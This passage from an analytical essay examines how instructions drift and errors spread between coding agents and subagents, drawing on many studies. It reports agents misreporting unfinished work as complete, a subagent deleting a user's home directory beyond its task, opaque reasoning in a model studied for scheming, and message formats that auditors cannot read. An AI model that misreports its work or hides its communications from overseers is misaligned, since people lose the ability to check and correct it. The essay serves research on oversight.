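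*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects two different models with a small trained network. Both models read the same question. The network converts the first model's cache into a form the second can use and merges it with the second model's own cache. Learned gates determine which layers receive the extra information. The second model then writes the answer. Training doesn't change either model. On multiple-choice tests, this method was about 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than having the models communicate in text, and roughly twice as fast.

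LatentMAS, from *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), needs no training. A language model normally turns its last layer's output into a word and takes that word as its next input. An agent in LatentMAS skips the word and feeds the output back in after a small mathematical adjustment. After a set number of steps, it passes its whole cache to the next agent, which continues from there. Only the last agent writes text.

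Zou and colleagues tested the method on nine benchmarks, including mathematics and programming problems. Compared with single models and teams that communicated in text, it raised accuracy by up to 14.6%, used 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens, and ran about four times as fast.

A system like this might have prevented the mistake in the rate limiter. If the orchestrator had passed on its full cache, the helper would have had access to the user's phrase "each API key", however the orchestrator interpreted it. But the harness can get the same benefit by copying the user's request into the brief, which adds a few dozen tokens and leaves a record anyone can read.

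The results also come from fairly small models and short problems with a known answer. A coding project can take hours and involve many changes to shared files, and an agent may need to ignore most of what another agent read. Passing on a full cache would bring back the overloaded context that subagents are supposed to avoid.

For an auditor, the size of the states is one obstacle. Qwen3-8B, a model of the kind used in these experiments, stores 8 sets of 128 keys and 128 values in each of its 36 layers. At 2 bytes per number, that makes 147,456 bytes for every token:

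36 layers × 8 sets × (128 + 128) numbers × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes

A 100-token message takes up a few hundred bytes as plain text and almost 15 million as a cache. A company could still afford to store the caches for important tasks, but nobody could read them. An auditor could load a saved cache into the receiving model and ask what the message contained. The model might give a plausible answer, but that answer would be new text, with no original to check it against.

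This removes the provider's best argument for unreadable messages. OpenAI can run a monitor on an encrypted brief because it can recover the exact words. To monitor internal states, the provider would need tools that interpret the numbers reliably, and those tools' mistakes would be hard to detect. A coding system using this method could still keep a readable statement of each task, but, as with the copy in issue 28058, the statement might not match what the other agent received.

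### Training that rewards short messages

Text can become hard to read even if nobody encrypts it. Suppose a company trains an orchestrator and its subagents together, rewards them when the finished code passes its tests, and subtracts a little for every token they use. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the messages. At first the agents might drop politeness and repetition, and the storage helper's brief could shrink to this:

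```
rl store: ctr/client, reset 60s, ret fn names
```

With more training, the agents might settle on abbreviations that only they understand, or give an ordinary word a special meaning. A special meaning would be harder to notice because the message would still look like English. If "client" came to mean "API key" between two agents that had trained together, a reader would mistake the word for an error, and a subagent from another company would probably misunderstand it and make a real error.

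A 2017 experiment shows that this kind of drift can happen. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained two agents to bargain over a set of objects. When both agents kept learning from the results, their language moved away from human language. The researchers prevented this by letting only one agent learn, so it had to remain intelligible to a fixed partner that had learned from human dialogues. Those agents were far simpler than today's coding models, and the researchers weren't penalizing long messages.

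More recently, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in its private reasoning in ways that were difficult to interpret. The paper didn't show that pressure to be brief had caused this. Messages between agents also differ from private reasoning because another model has to understand them, and models trained on human writing tend to understand plain language well.

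Concern about coding agents therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how training works. A company could test it by giving briefs from successive versions of its orchestrator to programmers and to a model that hadn't been trained with the orchestrator, then checking how accurately each could say what the task required. If both did worse with newer versions, the messages would be getting harder for outsiders to understand. When the provider encrypts the briefs, only the provider can run this test.

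## How far instructions change as they are passed on

Whether to read or restructure agents' messages depends first on how much an instruction changes each time it is passed on. If requirements nearly always arrive intact, a company can reasonably focus on checking the code. If they often change, tests written from the changed version will miss the errors, so the company needs to either read the messages or make sure every agent sees the user's original wording.

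Instruction drift is a change in what an instruction says or requires as agents restate it. The rate-limit task could produce several forms of it:

| Form of drift | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped constraint | "Keep the existing error format unchanged" | No mention of the error format |
| Vaguer wording | "Each API key" | "Per client" |
| Softened wording | "Keep the existing error format unchanged" | "Try to keep the error format similar" |
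| Hardened wording | "100 requests a minute" | "Never more than 100 requests in any 60 seconds" |
| Added requirement | Nothing about logging | "Log every refused request" |
| Guess restated as fact | "A client is probably one machine" | "The service identifies clients by IP address" |

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the related term "constraint drift" for a safety rule that loses its practical force. In one of its coding examples, "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files". In another, permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit production settings. Both examples are illustrations rather than measured cases. The definition also covers a rule that agents still repeat correctly but no longer follow, so counting the words that survive would miss some drift.

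### Retelling a text many times

The best-known measurement used repeated translation, not delegation. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate English book summaries, film scripts and news articles of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times. A separate model then broke each result into single facts and checked them against the original.

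In one article, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After the article had been translated into Thai and back 100 times, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation for colliding with a rock. The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the factual accuracy of the news articles translated by Llama 3.1 8B fell by an average of 0.004 per round trip through French and 0.018 through Thai. When two models shared a chain that ran through both languages, accuracy was down to 0.063 after ten rounds. Stricter prompts and less random word choice reduced the loss.

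Delegation differs from this in several ways. A coding request usually makes two or three hops, nobody translates it, and the models are much larger than the ones tested here, which had seven to nine billion parameters. Mohamed and colleagues also ran a version closer to delegation, in which the models rephrased 30 news articles in English and had to keep the full meaning. Facts still disappeared, but more steadily. These models had an easier job than an orchestrator in one respect, because they had to preserve everything, while an orchestrator has to decide what each subagent needs to know.

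*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) used texts resembling real briefs, each containing twelve facts, such as who owned a ticket, which software version to use and what the team must not roll back. Agents passed each brief on six times in one of five formats. DeepSeek-v4-flash kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, kept between 61% and 82%. The stronger model did best when it used ordinary prose and was instructed to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. It lost no facts that way, and its messages were 26% shorter than in JSON.

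*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling agents to relay a message as accurately as possible can artificially raise retention in this kind of experiment, so the result may be inflated. Zeng also cites a study of delegation in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Zeng attributes the difference to the task, since the stages in that study had to transform the content, whereas Zeng's agents only had to reissue it. Capable models can evidently copy a brief through six hops, so the greater risk comes when they choose what to include and how to word it.

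### When agents delegate work

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 office tasks in which the user explicitly limited what they could do. In one, the agents had to check and prepare payments to suppliers but issue none before the user approved. A model then read the full record of each run and judged whether the user's limit reached the agent doing the work intact.

Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents lost or weakened the limit in 44.7% of runs, compared with 1.2% for teams of the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily write more faithful briefs. For Sol, 92% of the losses came at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task.

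Most of these losses did no harm when Sol also did the work. Among teams with a supervisor, all-Sol teams took a forbidden action in only 1.0% of tasks, while teams in which Sol led and Nano carried out the work did so in 24.9%. Companies often choose the second arrangement because it is cheaper.

Xu and colleagues describe a coding incident from July 2026, though they didn't test coding agents. A user asked Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had never authorized. Because that explanation concerns access, the incident doesn't show that the one-directory limit was lost as instructions were passed between agents.

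Softening a requirement can be as harmful as omitting it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing agent correctly identified a requirement, such as a security approval that was still missing. A model then wrote the handoff under one of several conditions, and another agent chose what to do. In one example, the handoff mentioned the approval but called it a formality, and the receiving agent asked to send the document.

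When the handoff left the next agent to sort out the approval, the approval requirement was weakened in 76.7% of cases, and the receiving agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Compressing the message over several simulated hops weakened the requirement in 97.2% of cases but led to a forbidden action in only 31.9%. Sun and colleagues designed these conditions to strain the requirement, and they told the receiving agent that a caveat alone need not stop it. The results therefore show how handoffs can fail, but the rates don't estimate how often they do in ordinary work.

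### When a guess becomes a fact

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, followed uncertain information from document to document in a simulated sales department. In one run, a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount that the pricing committee hadn't approved, but the email to the customer presented it as approved.

| Document, in order | Misstated how certain the information was | Misstated what had been decided |
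|---|---|---|
| First summary | 94% | 2% |
| Customer database | 55% | 29% |
| Sales forecast | 54% | 25% |
| Draft email | 37% | 22% |
| Final email | 36% | 25% |

The first summary misstated the degree of certainty in 137 of 146 cases but rarely misreported the decision itself. Agents usually introduced errors about the decision at the next step, most often in the database's status field. Including a status field in a fixed message format therefore doesn't ensure that agents fill it in correctly.

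*Lost Before Translation* (2026) found a similar pattern over 100 retellings between AI agents. By the end, tentative claims had lost their qualifications. When the researchers then asked the model to present the result to a human reader, the average number of surviving details rose only from 8.7 to 8.8. An orchestrator's final answer therefore can't be expected to restore details that its subagents didn't pass back.

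### Constraints in real coding sessions

The closest evidence from coding concerns the summaries that agents write of their own long conversations. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, using a model to list the 269 constraints that users had given before a summary. A model judged that 81% of these constraints survived the summary, and a model from a different family judged that 75.5% did.

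The type of constraint made a large difference:

| Type of constraint | Share lost in one summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

"Limit each API key to 100 requests a minute" belongs in the first row, and "keep the existing error format unchanged" is closer to the last. On these figures, the error format requirement was more likely to be dropped. But the judge could only label a constraint as preserved or dropped, and it might well have labelled the rate limit as preserved even if "each API key" had become "per client".

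Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild two command-line programs under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth was missing 1.93, although the harness included an instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Some agents had begun cheating before the first summary, which may have made them less likely to repeat the rules. Both models are also older than the ones companies use now.

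A summary that an agent writes for itself differs somewhat from a brief for another agent. In the summary, the agent keeps what it needs to continue its own work. An orchestrator briefing a subagent may explain the task more carefully because the subagent is new to it, or may leave out more because each subagent gets only one part.

### A simple model of retention

Suppose each constraint survives a hop with probability *r*, independently of the others and of earlier hops. The probability that all *k* constraints survive *h* hops is then:

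P(all survive) = *r*^(*hk*)

If each constraint has a probability *r* = 0.95 of surviving each hop, a single constraint survives three hops with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. The probability that ten constraints all survive is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. An auditor who follows one constraint will therefore usually find it intact, even though most tasks with ten constraints lose at least one. For all ten to survive three hops 95% of the time, *r* would have to be about 0.998.

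In the model, cutting three hops to one raises the chance of keeping all ten constraints from 0.21 to 0.60, which supports the argument for fewer agents. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result for a vote passed along an unreliable chain, where the vote's signal shrinks by the same factor at every step. A chain helps only if the intermediate steps add new evidence, for example from a tool.

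Real handoffs differ from the model in ways that affect which remedy to choose. The value of *r* varies with the type of constraint. At the loss rates that Salle and colleagues measured, ten constraints about what to build would all survive one summary 53% of the time, but ten about what to leave alone would all survive only 1% of the time.

Constraints also get lost in groups, as when an orchestrator leaves out the last paragraph of a request and every constraint in it. If ten constraints always survived or disappeared together, the chance of keeping them all over three hops would be 0.86, the same as for one.

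Some hops also lose more than others. If every hop lost 5% of what reached it, about 35% of the losses over three hops would occur at the first. In teams with three layers of supervisors, Xu and colleagues found that 71.9% of the losses occurred at the first hop. With losses concentrated this way, removing a lower layer would help less than the formula predicts, and improving the orchestrator's first brief would help more.

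Finally, agents can recover a lost requirement. In the sales workflow, they corrected 60 of 96 handoff errors before the errors reached the customer. A coding agent might recover the error format from existing tests, but not a new limit per API key, because the repository contains nothing about it.

### Remedies

#### Sending the user's own words

The simplest remedy is to put the user's own words in every brief, as the `user_constraints` field does in the sample form.

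Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, tested this idea on mathematics problems. Their system solved each problem in stages, and every stage after the first normally received only the previous stage's output. In a second version, those stages also received the original problem. On one set of problems, this raised gemma-3-12B's accuracy from 15.0% to 55.5%, compared with 79.5% for a single call that solved the whole problem. Adding a similar amount of text with the problem's words blanked out didn't help.

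Giving the original problem to only one stage helped only if that stage came after the point where information was lost. In the rate limiter example, the orchestrator already has the request, so the copies should go to the limiter subagent and the helper. Giving a stage half of the problem recovered almost nothing, which suggests sending the whole request when it is short. This result may apply less to coding, because a mathematics problem may be unsolvable without one of its sentences, while a subagent can often do its part of a coding task with only some of the requirements.

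Some stages list the quantities in a problem. Bu and colleagues also found that simply telling these stages to include every relationship between the quantities reduced the loss for all nine models on that set of problems. In the rate-limit task, a list such as "100 requests, one minute, API keys" has all the right items but leaves out the fact that each key gets its own 100 requests.

The models in these tests had at most 24 billion parameters, and none of them was writing code. The principle probably carries over to larger models and coding tasks better than the size of the gain does.

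Following general advice on briefs doesn't ensure that the user's words reach the subagent. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends stating the exact question, the files and tools the subagent may use, the format of the answer, the criteria for success and when to stop. A brief could include all of these and still have "per client" in place of the user's wording. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) compared ordinary prompts with explicit written contracts in 64 coding runs on ten small tasks. The contracts made the work easier to review but didn't make it more correct.

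#### Pointing to a file

If the request is a 40-page specification, copying it into every brief would fill the subagents' context windows. The orchestrator can instead tell them which file to read. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for writing machine-checked proofs in which the orchestrator does this, attaching files such as a style guide, a list of statements known to be false, or notes from an agent that searched for useful results earlier. The subagent reads these files directly, so the orchestrator has no chance to reword them.

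A file helps only if the agent opens it and finds the relevant part. Salle and colleagues tried saving the whole conversation to a file before each summary and telling the agent where to find the file. This didn't consistently improve task results, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't measure whether the file helped agents keep to the user's constraints.

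For the rate limiter, the harness could save the request as `request.md` and block the helper from editing code until it has read the file. This ensures that the words "API key" enter the helper's context, but a request this short could be copied directly into the brief.

#### Having the receiver restate the task

A receiving agent can repeat its task in its own words before it starts, as pilots read back instructions from air traffic control. For example, it might write, "I will keep a separate counter for each IP address." Another agent can then see how it interpreted the task and correct any misunderstanding.

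The limiter subagent also has only the phrase "per client", so it might approve a wrong restatement. The restatement would have to go to the orchestrator or another checker that has the user's request. Even then, a helper that repeats "one counter per client" will pass without showing how it understands the phrase. The harness could instead send the helper a question about a concrete case, such as "If two keys send requests from one address, how many counters will you keep?"

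The available evidence concerns a different check by the receiver. Sun and colleagues took handoffs that had lost a requirement and told the receiving agent to check whether it had authorization. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but the handoffs were as faulty as before. Putting the full requirement back into the handoff reduced forbidden actions to zero, and the receiver recognized the requirement 99.2% of the time. An auditor would prefer to correct the handoff, because any later agent that reads it also gets the full requirement.

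Asking agents to share more isn't always enough. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search systems, found that instructing agents to report failed searches to the orchestrator brought only limited gains.

#### Comparing the last version with the first

The harness can also compare an agent's next action with the user's original request. Xu and colleagues tested two ways to do this. In the first, a separate agent turned the user's request into a list of permissions, and the harness checked every action against that list. In the second, agents passed the permissions along with the task and could narrow them at each handoff but never widen them.

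| | Check against the original request | Permissions passed down the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Fewer with every set of models | None |
| Necessary actions blocked | At most 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
| Fall in completed tasks | At most 4.5 points | Up to 36.3 points |
| Extra tokens | 6.6% to 19.3% | 16.2% to 42.0% |

Passing permissions down failed because the delegating agents couldn't foresee what later work would need and restricted that work too much. This result favours keeping the original instructions outside the chain of messages, where no agent can reword them.

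These checks concerned permissions, but "per client" is a mistake of meaning. A program that compares text would detect that "API key" has disappeared, but it would also flag many harmless paraphrases. A model could instead check whether any system could satisfy the helper's brief but violate the user's sentence, as a limiter that counts by address does. It could then compare the user's sentence with the finished code, where `request.remote_address` is easier to judge than the word "client".

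### An experiment on real repositories

None of these studies measures how often today's coding agents change a user's requirements when they brief each other in a real repository. An experiment could start with past requests to software projects, each request containing about ten constraints of different types. Some of the constraints should be impossible to recover from the code, like the limit per API key. Every constraint would need a hidden test that fails if an agent drops or misreads it, such as the test with two keys at one address.

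The researchers would run each task with a single agent, with one layer of subagents and with two layers. They would repeat the runs with the user's request attached to every brief. Reviewers who don't know whether the code passed would compare each constraint's original wording with its wording after every handoff, and label it as intact, vaguer, softened, hardened or dropped. The reviewers would also mark added requirements and guesses stated as facts. The researchers would need a product whose messages they can read, so they couldn't use one that encrypts them.

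They would also have to check that subagents do work where drift could matter. Lyu and colleagues allowed Codex to delegate but didn't require it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex started between 4 and 20 subagents per run, but in 29 of 30 runs they wrote no code. A vague brief to an agent that only searches files may never affect the product.

To distinguish a 95% retention rate per hop from a 98% rate, the researchers would need about 600 observations in each group, each of one constraint at one hop, even if losses were independent. Constraints in the same message tend to disappear together, so the researchers would need more observations, spread over at least a hundred tasks.

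The comparison with the hidden tests would matter most for the dispute. If many constraints changed as they were passed on but the code still met the original ones, a company could leave the messages alone and keep testing the code. If the code failed mainly where constraints had changed, and most of those failures disappeared once every brief included the user's request, the company should attach the request by default. If the failures persisted, it would have to examine how agents interpret clear instructions.

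## How errors and unstated assumptions spread between subagents

Even if every brief included the user's exact words, the finished code could still be wrong, because agents rely on each other's statements and make choices that the request doesn't cover. In error propagation, one agent says something false and others rely on it. In an assumption mismatch, two agents make different choices about something nobody mentioned, and their work doesn't fit together. An auditor can find a false statement in the log, but an assumption mismatch may not produce any faulty message.

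### Both failures in the rate limiter

Suppose the orchestrator has copied the request into every brief, so the storage helper correctly counts by API key. Each server keeps its own counters, but the helper tests its storage on only one machine and reports that "all servers share the counters". The limiter subagent repeats the statement, and the orchestrator passes it on. As a result, the documentation subagent promises customers an exact limit, and the test subagent tests with only one server. If the service runs on four servers that split the traffic evenly, a customer can send 400 requests a minute with one key, four times the limit. An auditor who searches the log for "counters" will find the helper's report and every message that repeated it.

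Now suppose the servers do share the counters, but the store that holds them sometimes goes offline. The two agents handle this differently:

```
# written by the storage helper
def increment(key):
    try:
        return store.add(key, 1)
    except StoreOffline:
        return 0

# written by the limiter subagent
try:
    if increment(key) > 100:
        refuse(request)
except StoreOffline:
    alert_engineer()
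```

The helper subagent assumed that a storage fault shouldn't stop customers from using the service, so its function returns a count of 0 when the store is offline. The limiter subagent assumed that the function would raise an error, which would alert an engineer. As a result, when the store goes offline, the service refuses no requests and alerts nobody. Either choice would have been reasonable if the other agent had known about it. The tests pass because the store is online when they run.

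No message mentions outages, so every message in the log can be true even though the two functions disagree. An auditor would recognize the omission as important only if they already suspected a problem with outages. The disagreement is visible only in the code, to someone who reads both functions together.

### What studies of failed runs have counted

The best-known classification of such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from runs of seven multi-agent frameworks, with six expert annotators. The published data cover 1,642 traces. On a sample of 15 traces, the human annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model that applied the same labels reached 0.77.

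MAST has 14 types of failure in three categories. System design problems, such as an agent disobeying its task specification, made up 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents made up 32.3% (36.9% on a subset of 210 traces), and poor verification of the result made up 23.5%.

That third of failures includes much more than missing information. The largest type, at 13.2% of all failures, was a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions. Agents went ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking in 6.8% of failures, and withheld information from another agent in only 0.85%. MAST has no separate type for two agents that make reasonable but incompatible choices. The closest type is failing to ask for clarification, but the helper in the outage example had no obvious reason to ask.

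The models in these traces, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that the systems behind MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Its own classification includes a more severe version of failing to ask for clarification, for agents that keep their state private. Coding subagents are in between, since they often share files but each has its own context window.

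The best current figures come from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*. They gave 354 programming tasks to three coding agents, once with subagents available and once without. Codex ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Code on Claude Opus 5 and Kimi Code on Kimi K3. Human annotators then read all 1,062 runs in which subagents were available and compared each with the single-agent run of the same task. Their agreement was 0.77. They found 804 instances of coordination failure in 650 runs, including these:

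| Coordination failure | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wrote to the same files or overwrote each other's work | 213 | 26.5% |
| Too many subagents used up the budget | 154 | 19.2% |
| A subagent stopped before its work was finished | 128 | 15.9% |
| Nobody took over a failed subagent's work | 42 | 5.2% |
| A brief left out a requirement | 23 | 2.9% |
| The main agent declared the whole task complete without verifying it | 18 | 2.2% |
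| Subagents had no agreed interface | 5 | 0.6% |

Incomplete briefs appeared in about 2% of runs and missing interface agreements in about 0.5%. By this count, agents damage each other's files far more often than they misunderstand each other.

The true rates for ordinary work may be higher. In most of these tasks, agents had to rebuild a program from a detailed specification or a working original, so two subagents in doubt could consult the same source. By contrast, neither the rate-limit request nor the old code specifies what should happen in an outage. Annotators are also more likely to notice an overwritten file than a mismatch that no test reveals.

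In one of Li and colleagues' cases, Kimi Code divided a Python package among five subagents but assigned none of them its core module. One subagent correctly reported that missing classes prevented a full test, but the submitted package still passed none of the official tests.

### When two agents write parts that must fit

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether coding agents can make their work compatible. In each of 652 tasks, two agents had to add different features to the same version of an open-source library. The features could coexist but involved overlapping or interdependent code. The agents worked in separate copies of the repository and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the changes and ran the tests for both features.

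When two agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 each built one of two features, they succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages reduced merge conflicts but had no statistically significant effect on success, although agents spent as much as 20% of their steps on them. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% of runs where no agent did. Successful pairs also mentioned more line numbers and file paths. These details help agents avoid editing the same lines, but they don't specify what the code should do. In one failed task, two agents never discussed the parameter values their code should use, but a reader could easily mistake their exchange for good teamwork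 because they had agreed on exactly which lines each would edit.

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent disregarded what its partner had clearly said it was doing. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. In the other 26%, communication broke down, for example when an agent didn't answer a direct question.

Errors can spread when one agent breaks a promise to another. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on that report and couldn't verify it because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the repository.

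A newer model had the same difficulty. *Relic* (2026), which presents a system for organizing teams of agents, reports that one Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26 of 47 CooperBench tasks alone, while two agents in the benchmark's standard arrangement completed 13. Two agents organized by Relic completed 28. The difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that a pair beats a single agent, but the rise from 13 to 28 suggests that much of the loss came from how the agents worked together and not from the model's ability to write code.

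#### Choices the specification leaves open

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) deliberately created mismatched assumptions. Two Claude Sonnet 4 agents each wrote some of a class's methods without seeing how the class stored the data those methods shared. One had instructions to use lists and the other to use dictionaries.

Two agents' combined code passed 58.2% of its tests when they had a full specification that named the data structures, and 24.6% when they had only the methods' names and parameters. The pass rate for a single agent that could see the data structures fell from 88.6% to 55.8%. Detailed instructions helped both arrangements, but dividing the work still lowered the pass rate by about 30 percentage points.

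Chacón Sartori planted the opposing preferences, so these results show how much damage a mismatch can do, not how often agents produce one unprompted. The attempted repairs are more useful for designing a check. Another agent tried to merge pairs of methods written from the bare specification. When it received the full specification, its code passed 88.9% of the tests. Giving it a list of the conflicts instead didn't help, probably because knowing that one agent used a list and the other a dictionary doesn't show which one the class needs.

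#### Changes that pass separately and fail together

Testing each subagent's work separately can't reveal a mismatch that appears only when the work is combined. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, a store of recent answers, and makes the existing update function clear the old price from it. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Both changes work alone and merge without conflict. Together, they can make the service return a cached price of 100 after the price has dropped to 80.

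To measure this kind of interference, Xia and colleagues ran the same tests on each change alone and on the two combined, and counted failures that appeared only in the combination. They first had agents write their own versions of pairs of real changes to Django, a framework for building websites, without seeing each other's work. Interference occurred in one of 834 runs. It occurred in 105 of 108 runs on tasks where a script changed a function that the agent's code had to call.

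Neither figure estimates how often interference happens in ordinary work. The real changes had already been reviewed, which may have removed incompatibilities, and the researchers built the other tasks to contain them. A message about the scripted change prevented the failure in 82% of runs, but that message was accurate and described a finished change. A subagent working in parallel with another can often describe only what it plans to do.

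### Larger groups and facts that only one agent knows

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy browser game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Giving the agents set roles or putting one in charge as "CEO" made little difference, and the games were consistently bad.

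The models differed more in how they coordinated. As swarms grew, they merged a smaller share of their pull requests into the main codebase, and this share fell most for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In the 80-agent swarms, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Agents often abandoned requests that conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share while its agents also worked on the same files as each other.

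A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents cooperated well or that they hardly worked together. Working in separate files prevents overwriting, the most common problem in Li and colleagues' runs, but it doesn't prevent assumption mismatches. The storage helper and the limiter subagent could work in separate files and still make conflicting assumptions about outages.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, but individual agents also held facts that should have changed the decision. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups running other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

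Human groups often fail the same way. People keep a fact to themselves, or mention it but don't press it once the others agree. The limiter subagent's finding about the company's monitoring program could be lost this way. If the subagent mentions it only once, and every other report is positive, the orchestrator may finish the task without an exemption. The log would then contain a true and important statement that nobody used, and an audit that looks only for false statements would miss it.

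### How much errors grow under different team structures

Early studies of error propagation planted mistakes and measured the effects. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, did this in six systems running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or intercepted its messages and replaced some lines with wrong ones.

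Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk back and forth as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical ones. Of the four tasks, code generation had the largest drop, at 22.6%. Errors that left the code valid but made it do something other than what was instructed did more harm than syntax errors, which are usually easier to notice.

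The reassuring result for hierarchies applies only partly to a coding system with an orchestrator. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems, several agents worked on the same problem, and one at the top compared their answers. A coding orchestrator usually gives each part to one subagent. In the rate-limit task, the orchestrator has only one version of the counter storage, so it can't find errors by comparing versions. In that respect the task is closer to a linear system, with the helper reporting to the limiter subagent and the limiter subagent to the orchestrator.

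*From Spark to Fire* traces how a single false statement spreads. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that in chain-shaped workflows, such as MetaGPT's, a planted error advanced one agent at a time. Where agents have several sources, repeated exposure makes them more likely to adopt it. If an agent has probability *p* of believing the error each time it comes up, and the occasions are independent, the chance that it believes the error after *n* exposures is:

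P(adopts the error) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.3, one exposure gives a 30% chance and three give about 66%. Suppose an agent reads in the task list, the documentation and a code comment that all servers share the counters. All three statements come from the helper's one report, though they look like separate confirmations. A log that records where each agent got the claim would let an auditor or the orchestrator count the claim once.

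#### What "17 times" means

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four team structures across 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. Decentralized agents debated each other. Centralized teams had an orchestrator, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and some messages between subagents.

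| Structure | Error amplification in traces | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The figure of 17.2 estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the traces. It doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralized teams, the ratio was about 1.0. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, trace-level amplification on its own didn't significantly predict performance.

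On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs, single agents solved 52.2% of tasks, centralized teams 50.6% and independent teams 44.4%. Kim and colleagues used only 20 bugs for each combination, so individual scores could be off by around 20 percentage points. The averages suggest that an orchestrator can prevent much of the loss from combining unchecked work, but not that orchestrated teams fix more bugs than a single agent.

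### What an orchestrator can stop

In Kim and colleagues' centralized teams, the orchestrator compared the subagents' reasoning before it combined their results. This seems to have helped most with omissions. Agents in independent teams failed to use already established information in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centralized teams.

An orchestrator is well placed to check subagents' claims because their reports reach it before it briefs anyone else. It also has the user's request and can run the combined code. When the helper's claim about shared counters arrives, the orchestrator could start two servers and send each one request with the same key. If the second server returns a count of 1 instead of 2, the claim is false, and the orchestrator can keep it from reaching the documentation and test subagents.

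An orchestrator that forwards reports without checking them can spread one helper's false claim to all the top-level subagents at once, because it writes all their briefs. Those briefs may not show that the claim came from a single helper.

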